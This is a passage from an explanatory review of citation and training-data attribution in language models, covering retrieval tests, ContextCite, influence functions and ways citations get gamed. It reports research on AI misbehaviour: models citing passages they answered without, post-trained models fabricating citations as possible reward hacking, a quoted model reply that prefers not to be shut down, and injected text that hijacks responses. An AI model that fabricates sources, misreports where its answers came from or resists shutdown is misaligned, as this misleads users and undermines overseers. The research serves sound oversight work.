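Small editing oversights can also distort the results. At first, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage could be headed "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave the year as 2029. A model that took "2016" from the title was using the document, but the test counted its answer as coming from memory. Editing the titles too, and dropping questions that contained the date, cut the rate of answers counted as coming from memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

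The models usually cited passages even when they answered from memory. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters did so in 89% to 100% of such answers. For example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave the date as 1866.

The usual automated check for support, an inference model of the kind that measures citation precision, did no better than chance at distinguishing answers recalled from memory from those based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization. That may well be true in ordinary use, but in this experiment no passage agreed with an answer from memory, because the edit had removed the original date from all of them. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, so the result also shows a weakness in the checkers they used.

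In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave both the false date and the date the model recalled, with a warning that the source might be wrong. When the passages gave 2029 as the year of the last season of *Jersey Shore*, for instance, the answer repeated the date but added that it looked like an error. Abbas and colleagues count this as following the passage, but it is more useful to an overseer than an answer that gives either date without mentioning the conflict.

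### What happens inside the model when it cites

Van Dort and Heuss, in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal components that cause Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite. They gave the model a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then used *activation patching*, which copies the output of one internal component from one run into the other. If the copied output makes the model more likely to write an opening bracket instead of ending the sentence, that component helps cause the citation.

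The decision began with a match between names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the model passed that information to "Uganda" in the question. The question's wording was the same in both runs, but swapping the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation.

Many components in the middle layers then contributed to the citing behaviour. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of this behaviour, but no single head could restore much of it. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on citing. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may rely on a shallow cue and run in parallel with answering.

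They also used the components to control citations. Multiplying by 1.2 the outputs of the components that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Reducing the outputs of the components that citing depends on to 60% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

This helps explain why a cartoon summary that mentions the Joker could attract a citation about the Joker. But the irrelevant sentences in the experiment were usually about a different subject, so matching names reliably showed whether a document was relevant. A sentence such as "Uganda exports coffee" would be a better test, because it names the right country without answering the question. The researchers also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answer. They therefore can't say how much the processes for answering and citing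 overlap.

Other evidence suggests that models do retain some information about where their answers came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer a question. They then edited each model's cache, which stores the internal results of processing each earlier word, and asked the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

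Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the model's reply, so the model wasn't rereading the document to decide. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but with a document supporting that answer in only one of them. When they copied the cached question and answer from one run to the other, the reply changed to match the run they had copied from in every eligible case, so it depended on a trace left while the model was answering.

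The trace might record only that a suitable document was *available*. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that the replies are accurate in general. They also asked a separate question after the answer, whereas van Dort and Heuss studied citations within the answer itself. A model might keep a trace of its source but mostly ignore it when choosing a citation.

### Removing passages to see what the answer depends on

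A system can test which retrieved passages affected an answer by removing them, without relying on the model's own citations. The simplest method is *leave-one-out*, which deletes each passage in turn and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. This requires one run per passage, or per sentence if the system scores individual sentences.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to use fewer runs:

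1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and compute the probability *p* that the model would still give its original answer. Repeat this for several random selections.
3. Convert each probability to a *logit*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
4. Fit the formula logit ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stayed and 0 if it was deleted. The fitting method, called LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

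The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. Suppose the method finds that *b* is −4, sentence A has a weight of 5, sentence B has a weight of 3, and the others have weights of 0. It then predicts:

| Text supplied | Logit | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 98% |
| Everything except A | −1 | 27% |
| Everything except B | 1 | 73% |
| Everything except A and B | −4 | 2% |

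In one real example about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences, and the method needed only 32 random deletions. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the answer.

This method can find a sentence that the model misread, which a check for support would miss because the sentence influenced the answer without supporting it. It can also reveal hidden instructions in a retrieved page. In tests with text designed to take over the model's response, ContextCite ranked that text as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

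Other work reduces the computation that leave-one-out itself requires. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reuses calculations from earlier runs, substitutes a smaller model for the original, and tests large blocks of text before smaller ones. These shortcuts do not guarantee a limit on the size of their errors. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee under certain conditions.

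The method reduces each word's influence gradually instead of deleting the word. The gradient, computed in one backward pass, measures how the output responds to a slight reduction in each word's influence. The effect of removing a word completely also depends on curvature and interactions between words, which the method estimates by measuring how the gradient changes in random directions. It then individually tests the few words whose estimates are likely to have the largest errors.

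To keep errors proportional to ε, the method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations, regardless of the length of the text. Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the more complex effects shrink quickly. They call this property *stability*, and their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, were consistent with it.

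### When the model already knows the answer

Recent tests confirm that these methods predict the effect of deletions well. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite with three models on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. ContextCite's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.97 with the actual effects of random deletions, where 1 means it ranked the effects perfectly.

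But like other deletion tests, the scores are less useful when the model has also memorized the fact in a passage. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage that correctly says a command works in an older version of the programming library pandas. If the model has memorized this, the passage gets a low score, just as an irrelevant one would.

One study trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared the scores before and after. Scores from ContextCite and two other removal methods tended to fall after training, and the methods' rankings of the passages changed considerably.

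Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But if the score is meant to measure whether the answer depended on the passage, a lower score may be correct, since the model can now answer without it. A lower score doesn't prove that the passage was irrelevant or unused.

The methods were also adapted to identify which passages contained knowledge from the training documents and which contained new information. The best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was demanding because a passage's presence in the training data doesn't show whether the model answered from the passage or from memory.

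Abbas and colleagues tested that more directly, using the answers they had sorted with false facts. They measured how well each method separated answers based on memory from answers based on the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.507, and leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model.

Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed date with and without the passages gave a better signal, scoring 0.79 on average. But this mainly detects whether the model could already give the original date without any passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of those when given one.

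## Experiments that remove or change training data

A training example's *leave-one-out effect* is the change in the model's behaviour after retraining without that example. Measuring it requires a new training run, whereas deleting a retrieved passage and running the model again takes seconds. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect, most often with influence functions.

### Deriving the influence function

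Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. The method calculates how a trained model's weights would shift if one example had counted very slightly less in training.

The calculation uses gradients and a Hessian. The *gradient* of the loss on an example lists how fast that loss rises as each weight in the model increases. Training on the example moves the weights in the opposite direction. The *Hessian*, a matrix, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. If the training loss is a bowl with the finished model at the bottom, the Hessian describes how steep the sides are in each direction.

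The inverse of the Hessian converts the gradient of the removed example's loss into a change in the weights. The same gradient changes the weights a lot in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and only slightly where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points to removing the example.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the derivation in full. In outline, for a training example *z* and a query *q*:

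1. Training finds the weights θ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples, (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ).
2. Now add a small extra term, ε*L*(*z*, θ), to the quantity that training minimises. Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels *z*'s share of the average, which removes it from the training set.
3. At the bottom of the bowl the gradient is zero, so (1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0.
4. When ε changes, θ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives *H* · dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ).
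5. Multiplying by −1/*n* estimates how the weights would move if *z* were gone. Multiplying that by the query's gradient estimates how the loss on the query would change:

change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

If the result is positive, removing *z* would make the model's answer to *q* less probable, so *z* helped to produce that answer. If it is negative, removing *z* would make the answer more probable.

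### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model is a single number, and training finds the number with the smallest average squared distance from 1, 2, 3 and 10. That number is the mean, 4. Without the 10, it is 2.

The influence estimate is slightly different. The loss on the 10 is (θ − 10)², and its gradient at θ = 4 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The Hessian is the second derivative of the average loss, which is 2. The estimated change is therefore −12 / (2 × 4) = −1.5, which gives a new value of 2.5.

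| Number removed | True new mean | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 |

The estimates are too small because they use the curvature from all four numbers, although only three remain after one is removed. Each estimated shift is three quarters of the true one, so the estimates still rank the four numbers correctly. With a million numbers, the estimates would be too small by only one part in a million.

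The second half of the formula adds another error. If the query is the number 2, the model's squared error on it is 4. Removing the 10 lowers this error to 0, a change of −4. The formula predicts a change of 4 × (−12) / (2 × 4) = −6, which would make the squared error negative. The prediction has the correct sign, because the 10 did make the model's error larger, but the formula extends a straight line past the point where the real curve levels off.

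Influence estimates work well for simple models with many examples. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on handwritten digits, picked the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one prediction, and retrained the model without each of them in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

### Why large networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers of language models usually stop earlier, when the loss surface is still flat or curves downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the original formula is then undefined. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so inverting it would mean dividing by zero.

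Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe the usual fix. Researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant, called *damping*, to the curvature in every direction. In the four-number example, damping of 1 would raise the curvature from 2 to 3 and shrink the estimated shift from −1.5 to −1.

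*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the repaired formula estimates how the weights would move if the example's importance changed while a penalty kept the model near its current weights and predictions. Retraining from scratch involves no such penalty and could produce a quite different model.

Random variation between training runs can easily hide the effect of one example. Two runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. To average out this variation, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds to measure the true effects of removing each of 50 sequences from a training set of only 1,024. This took 2,550 training runs, even with a small GPT-2 model. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites work which found that examples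 seen early or late in training have an outsized effect on the final model, whereas the standard formula ignores when the model saw an example.

Training examples can be redundant, just as retrieved passages can. If forty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may have an effect close to zero, so even a perfect leave-one-out estimate could make all forty look unimportant.

### Approximating the Hessian

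Even the repaired formula needs a shortcut. A small GPT-2 model has about 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three substitutes, using gradients that they had compressed to save memory:

- *Gradient similarity* ignores curvature altogether. An example scores highly if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's.
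- *TrackStar* measures which directions are common among the gradients of the training examples and queries, and gives those directions less weight. A pull that almost every sentence exerts then counts for little.
- *K-FAC* treats each layer of the network separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this replaces about 348 billion entries with about 1.2 million. It assumes that the inputs and the gradients are statistically independent.

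A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of K-FAC's error with another pass through the data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used it to calculate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work were image models with 300 million. They checked their estimates against the penalised problem that the repaired formula solves, and left open how well solutions to that problem reflect what happens in training.

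### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against real retraining in November 2026. Instead of removing single examples, they removed every example they could find that had a particular property:

1. *Isolate.* They filtered out the sentences with a certain grammatical pattern, or those that could teach a certain fact.
2. *Verify.* They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, and kept the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
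3. *Recover.* They calculated which training sentences most influenced the full model on those queries, and checked how many of the top ten had the property.

For the grammatical patterns, each query was a pair of sentences such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore". The full model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs. Without the relevant training sentences, accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. They also ran BM25, a standard keyword search, as a baseline.

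| Property removed | Top-ten precision, best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are *few* cars" (not "all cars") | 86% | Lower |
| "*Which girls* ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm *not* playing *anymore*" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt *himself*" (not "herself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

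K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Keyword search did perfectly on "himself" because the pattern depends on a few specific words.

The comparison is less fair to keyword search on facts. When the researchers contrasted "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", the word "Paris" canceled out, so the search only matched sentences that mention France. Keyword search improved substantially when they ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. An overseer would normally have to use that simpler ranking, because the contrast requires knowing which answer is correct. For the "anymore" and "himself" patterns, influence functions worked well only with the contrast.

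### What influences a fact

For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences for a fact contained both of its entities, such as Paris and France, and 66% contained just one. Some of the top ten were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these partly to their scoring method, which gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text.

The estimates may be poor, or the model may really learn from such sentences. A model that has seen "Paris" very often may favour it as an answer, whatever the question. Sindlinger and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible, but they did not retrain the model with only the single-entity sentences removed, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

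The low precision for facts is also partly due to a strict definition of success. A sentence counted as a success only if it mentioned both entities, but for less common entities the filter had also removed sentences that mentioned just one. Some of the sentences counted as misses were therefore among those whose removal made the model forget the fact.

Retraining gave a less clear answer for facts than for grammar. The full Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus mentioned often enough. When the researchers removed the sentences that seemed to teach these facts and retrained the model, it lost 261 of them but could still identify the other 400 or so. The filter may have missed some wordings, and the model may have inferred some answers from related facts. Either way, a sentence that states a fact is not always necessary for the model to learn it.

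### Invented facts and diluted evidence

Invented facts give a cleaner test, because they can't have been in the model's earlier training data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. They asked the model for a function's output in a format that the documents had not used, and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that taught the model that output.

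When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, the share of documents recovered by TRAK, a gradient-based method, fell from about 90% to below 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that imitated the question's format but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. Keyword search worked well in every case because each function had a distinctive name.

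Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Once a model has learned a fact well, *p* for the token that states it might be 0.99, so this factor cuts the token's gradient by 99%. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the gradient further among words unrelated to the fact.

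They removed the factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with a simple gradient method, making both changes raised the share of correct documents recovered from 1% to 100%, while either change alone raised it to 30% to 35%. Removing the factor also improved results up to 4.9-fold on an existing benchmark that measures the effect of retraining.

Finding the documents that state a fact differs slightly from estimating leave-one-out effects. When 50 documents teach the same function, removing one probably has little effect, so a low score for it may be a correct estimate. But that score doesn't help someone who wants to know where the model learned the function.

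### Sentences that teach grammar indirectly

Some of the strongest evidence for influence functions comes from removing training examples that don't contain the pattern being studied. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence, then trained new models without the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern.

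Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns in all five models they tested. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy also fell further than when they removed sentences chosen by a keyword search.

Removing the sentences selected for one pattern mainly affected that pattern, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 on other patterns. Many of these sentences shared part of the pattern's structure. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues write that a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee", because both link a later word back to the boy.

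At most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern, and for 14 of the 15 patterns the share was below 19%. An overseer who searched only for examples that resemble the output would therefore miss most of this evidence. But the experiment supports the ranking for large groups of sentences, and doesn't establish that any particular sentence near the top had an effect.

### Deleting and rewriting fine-tuning examples

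Removing influential examples works less well in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on examples of good responses. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) studied seven behaviours of a fine-tuned model, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users "your feelings are valid". They scored 25,000 training examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned the model again. For most behaviours, removing these examples worked no better than removing random ones. Variations of "your feelings are valid" appeared in only about 0.2% of the examples, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less often.

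Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the other behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of a general assistant persona. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out those behaviours too, which supports their explanation. If they are right, that would also help explain why removal worked for Dai and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch.

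In a second test, Rosser and Lee knew which training data caused the bad behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the risky advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing examples | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
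|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Another language model reads each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The bad advice was easy to recognize here, so reading the examples worked better than estimating their influence. Reading would work less well for examples that influence a behaviour without resembling it.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to select influential examples making up 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. They either deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses. They mainly targeted abstention on questions that have no reliable answer. Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting or reweighting the examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses strongly shifted the behaviour in whichever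 direction the researchers chose.

The same contrast appeared for refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard safety test, the fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly helped it refuse lowered the score only to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random ones.

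The influence scores evidently identified places in the training data where a new lesson would have a large effect. That is useful to a developer who wants to correct a behaviour, and also to an attacker. But it isn't evidence that the original responses caused the behaviour, because rewriting them adds a lesson that the training data did not contain. Influence scores are meant to predict the effect of deleting or reweighting examples, and the results for those changes were poor.

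### Attributing a concept instead of one output

Weak results may be partly due to the query. An influence function normally starts from the exact words of one answer, so it tends to rank training examples with similar wording highly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". The query's gradient then measures how the weights affect that trait, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

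They tested the method on four fine-tuning datasets where half the examples contained something harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model's answers substantially less "evil", as rated by another language model. In the main experiment, Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. As in Rosser and Lee's second test, a large and distinct part of the data caused the behavior, which probably makes the responsible examples easier to find than in ordinary fine-tuning data.

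Kowal and colleagues also simplified the method to measure only how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, and often worked about as well. The simplified score identifies examples that express the trait, which may be enough for filtering. But it no longer estimates what would happen without an example, so it is weaker evidence of cause.

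### When attribution methods disagree

If two attribution methods chose the same training examples, an overseer might have more confidence in both. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five kinds of task. Each method used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap.

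Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately at best on how to rank the training data. Methods that used different kinds agreed less, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. This pattern was stable across models.

The choice of method can therefore determine which examples an overseer sees. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method gives the answer they want. Their study did not retrain models to check which rankings were right. Agreement between the methods would not have shown this either, because similar methods can share the same errors.

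### PRISM's faster estimates

PRISM, the language model that builds its predictions from learned prototypes, allows much faster influence estimates. Ley and colleagues calculate influence only through the prototypes instead of through all the model's weights. Each position in the training text activates only a few prototypes, so the system can store a short record of which ones were active and how strongly. It can then compare a query with these records without running the model on the training text again.

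They tested this on a version with 124 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. On the same hardware, the full prototype method was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC, but with the stored records it was 470 times as fast. These times are for answering a query once the records exist.

The shortcut kept roughly 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype method ranked in its top 5%. This shows how well the shortcut reproduces the full method, not how often either is right. The prototype rankings also overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, but Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a strong reference and "not as ground truth".

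The prototypes may make the calculation more reliable as well as faster. Inverting a matrix can magnify small errors, and the *condition number* measures by how much. Training the prototypes to form clusters reduced this number from about 62 million to 456 for the matrix that describes how prototypes interact. But the method holds the rest of the network fixed, so a story that helped train the backbone to recognize a certain kind of sentence could have greatly affected the output without receiving a high score. Finding out how much this matters would require removing high-scoring stories and retraining the model.

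### Influence without support

An accurate influence score would show that a training example influenced an output, but not that the example supports it. In one example from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant asked to consent to being shut down replied that it would prefer "to continue existing and learning". The researchers searched part of the training corpus for the passages that most influenced this reply in a model with 52 billion parameters.

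The top result was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both passages share the reply's theme of wanting to go on living, but neither is a good reason to refuse a shutdown. For a much smaller model, the top results shared only words with the reply. One was an article about a governing coalition with "no right to continue existing". Grosse and colleagues did not retrain either model without these passages, and they calculated influence for the models before the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants.

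A training example that resembles the input can also make the correct output less likely. Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made their model less likely to recognize another 7. A system that justified its decision by showing past images with the same label could have cited this one as a precedent, even though it had made that decision less likely.

Suppose a medical assistant recommends a dose of a drug, and the training example estimated to have influenced it most is a forum post about a different drug. The estimate may be wrong, or the model may have learned from many such posts to answer questions about doses with confidence. An overseer could test the second explanation by removing or rewriting all the similar posts, training the model again, and seeing whether it still recommends that dose. The post doesn't show whether the dose is safe, so the overseer would still need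 to check the dose against a medical source.

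## How citations and attributions can be gamed

In most experiments so far, nobody stood to gain from a particular citation. Outside the laboratory, training may reward a model for looking well sourced, a publisher gains visitors when an AI system cites its pages, and a data seller may earn more if its examples get high influence scores. A developer may also want a system to look more accountable than it is. Each of these parties controls a different part of the system, so a check that catches gaming by one can miss gaming by another.

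### Whether models learn to invent citations

A model can game citations without intending to deceive. If the people or programs scoring its answers prefer ones with sources but never look the sources up, an invented reference scores as well as a real one. *Reward hacking* is when a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether fake citations fit this description, using predictions and an analysis plan registered before any model was queried.

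The rival explanation is that a model invents a source because it can't recall a real one. To separate the two, Naboulsi used 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medicine, divided equally among three situations:

- A well-known source exists.
- A source exists, but so few works cite it that the model has probably not memorised it.
- No source exists, so any citation is fake.

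Twelve open-weight models from three families, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, answered questions without a search tool. Each family included a *base* model, which has only learned to continue text, and versions from three successive stages of *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant. Every model answered each question under four prompts: the question alone, the question plus a request for at least two citations, the question plus a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and the question plus a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained any fake citation and as honest if it contained no citations.

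| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training raises fabrication most where a real but obscure source exists | Not supported; fabrication rose in all three situations |
| Asking for citations raises fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models | Supported |
| A model's internal activations distinguish its fake citations from its real ones | Partly supported, on one model with 8 billion parameters |
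| A judge that sees only surface features of the citations prefers post-trained answers | Supported, almost entirely because those answers cite more |

The clearest evidence comes from changing the prompt while leaving the model alone. These are the estimated shares of answers with a fake citation:

| Models | Question only | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

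When asked for a long answer, post-trained models included fake citations in about 45% of their answers, so length explains only part of the increase. Most base models stopped citing when the prompt asked for sources, so their low figures don't show that they are careful. Naboulsi later added three more models and found a similar contrast, but one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, with fakes rising from 47.8% to 71.7% of its answers.

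Post-training seems partly responsible for the fabrication. On questions with an obscure source, fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions trained from them. It is much less clear that a *reward* caused the rise. The odds of a fabricated answer were already about 10 times as high as in the base models after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. They were about 17 times as high as in the base models after each of the two later stages. A reward could explain some of the later increase, but hardly the initial one.

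The failed prediction also weakens the case for reward hacking. With twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi expected. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the result leaned slightly in the opposite direction.

Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models also follow instructions more readily, so a model that can't look anything up may invent two references just because the prompt asked for two. To distinguish this from reward hacking, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models.

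Naboulsi's study shows that a poorly designed reward would favour models that fabricate citations. Naboulsi trained a simple judge on four surface features, including the number of citations and whether they were in a standard format. The judge chose the post-trained answer over the base answer in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% when both answers had the same number of citations, so it relied mostly on that number. DeepRubric's reward also rises with the number of citations, but it counts only those that match a retrieved snippet, so an invented source adds nothing.

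The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. A language model with web search judged most of the citations. Naboulsi, the only person to label a sample by hand, found that about 80% of the model's "fabricated" verdicts were right and that it caught about 78% of the fakes. The study also included no closed frontier models, and its models answered from memory, whereas many deployed systems search first.

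### Publishers who shape pages for AI systems

Once a system searches the web, page owners have a reason to influence what it finds. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, a 2026 paper, describes citations as the main route from an AI answer to the original page. It mentions an analysis in which visitors from AI search were 23 times as likely as ordinary search visitors to take the action a website wanted, such as buying something.

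An industry called generative engine optimization now advises publishers on how to get cited, such as by adding a list of frequently asked questions. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, checked whether such advice works. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days from small models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with web search switched on. Most of the questions were about home internet service in the United States.

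| Feature of the page | Difference in citations, across websites | Difference in citations, within a website |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels | +7.5% | −5.3% |

All four features seem to help in comparisons across websites, but none has a statistically significant effect among pages of the same website. This is probably because websites that already attract many citations use these features more. For example, FAQs appear on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter.

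Matching the wording of users' questions was more promising. Within a website, pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question received 15.5% more citations. This is a correlation, so the pages may have differed in other ways. A page that addresses the question is also often a better source, so a close match isn't necessarily gaming. But wording can attract a citation without adding support. Khan and Bhuyan showed this by copying four words into a summary of a Batman cartoon.

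A publisher's control is limited because the search step matters much more than the page's format. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations within a website, compared with 2.8% for the properties of the pages. ChatGPT also rewrites each question into new searches every time, and publishers can't see those searches. Even a perfect check of its citations would miss some commercial influence, because 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page.

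Planting a claim may be easiest when no other page discusses the subject. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week but did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers tried. This may be because the invented concept had no competing pages.

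Some companies publish lists of the best products in their field and rank themselves first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summaries above Google's search results now cite such lists 38% less. The tactic also often fails to win a recommendation, since 83% of the AI answers that cited such a list left out the company that had ranked itself first.

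### Data sellers who raise their own scores

A web publisher competes for links, but a data seller could be competing for money. Some researchers have proposed paying data providers according to how much their examples influenced a model. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, tested a scheme that pays for the 100 training examples with the highest influence on each test case. A dishonest provider made small changes to its own images or text before submitting them, which increased its share of the payments:

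| Training data | Attribution method | Share before | Share after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple linear model | Influence functions | 0.98% | 6.31% | 6.4 |
| MNIST digits, neural network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 6.0 |
| A smaller set of digits | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% | 1.9 |
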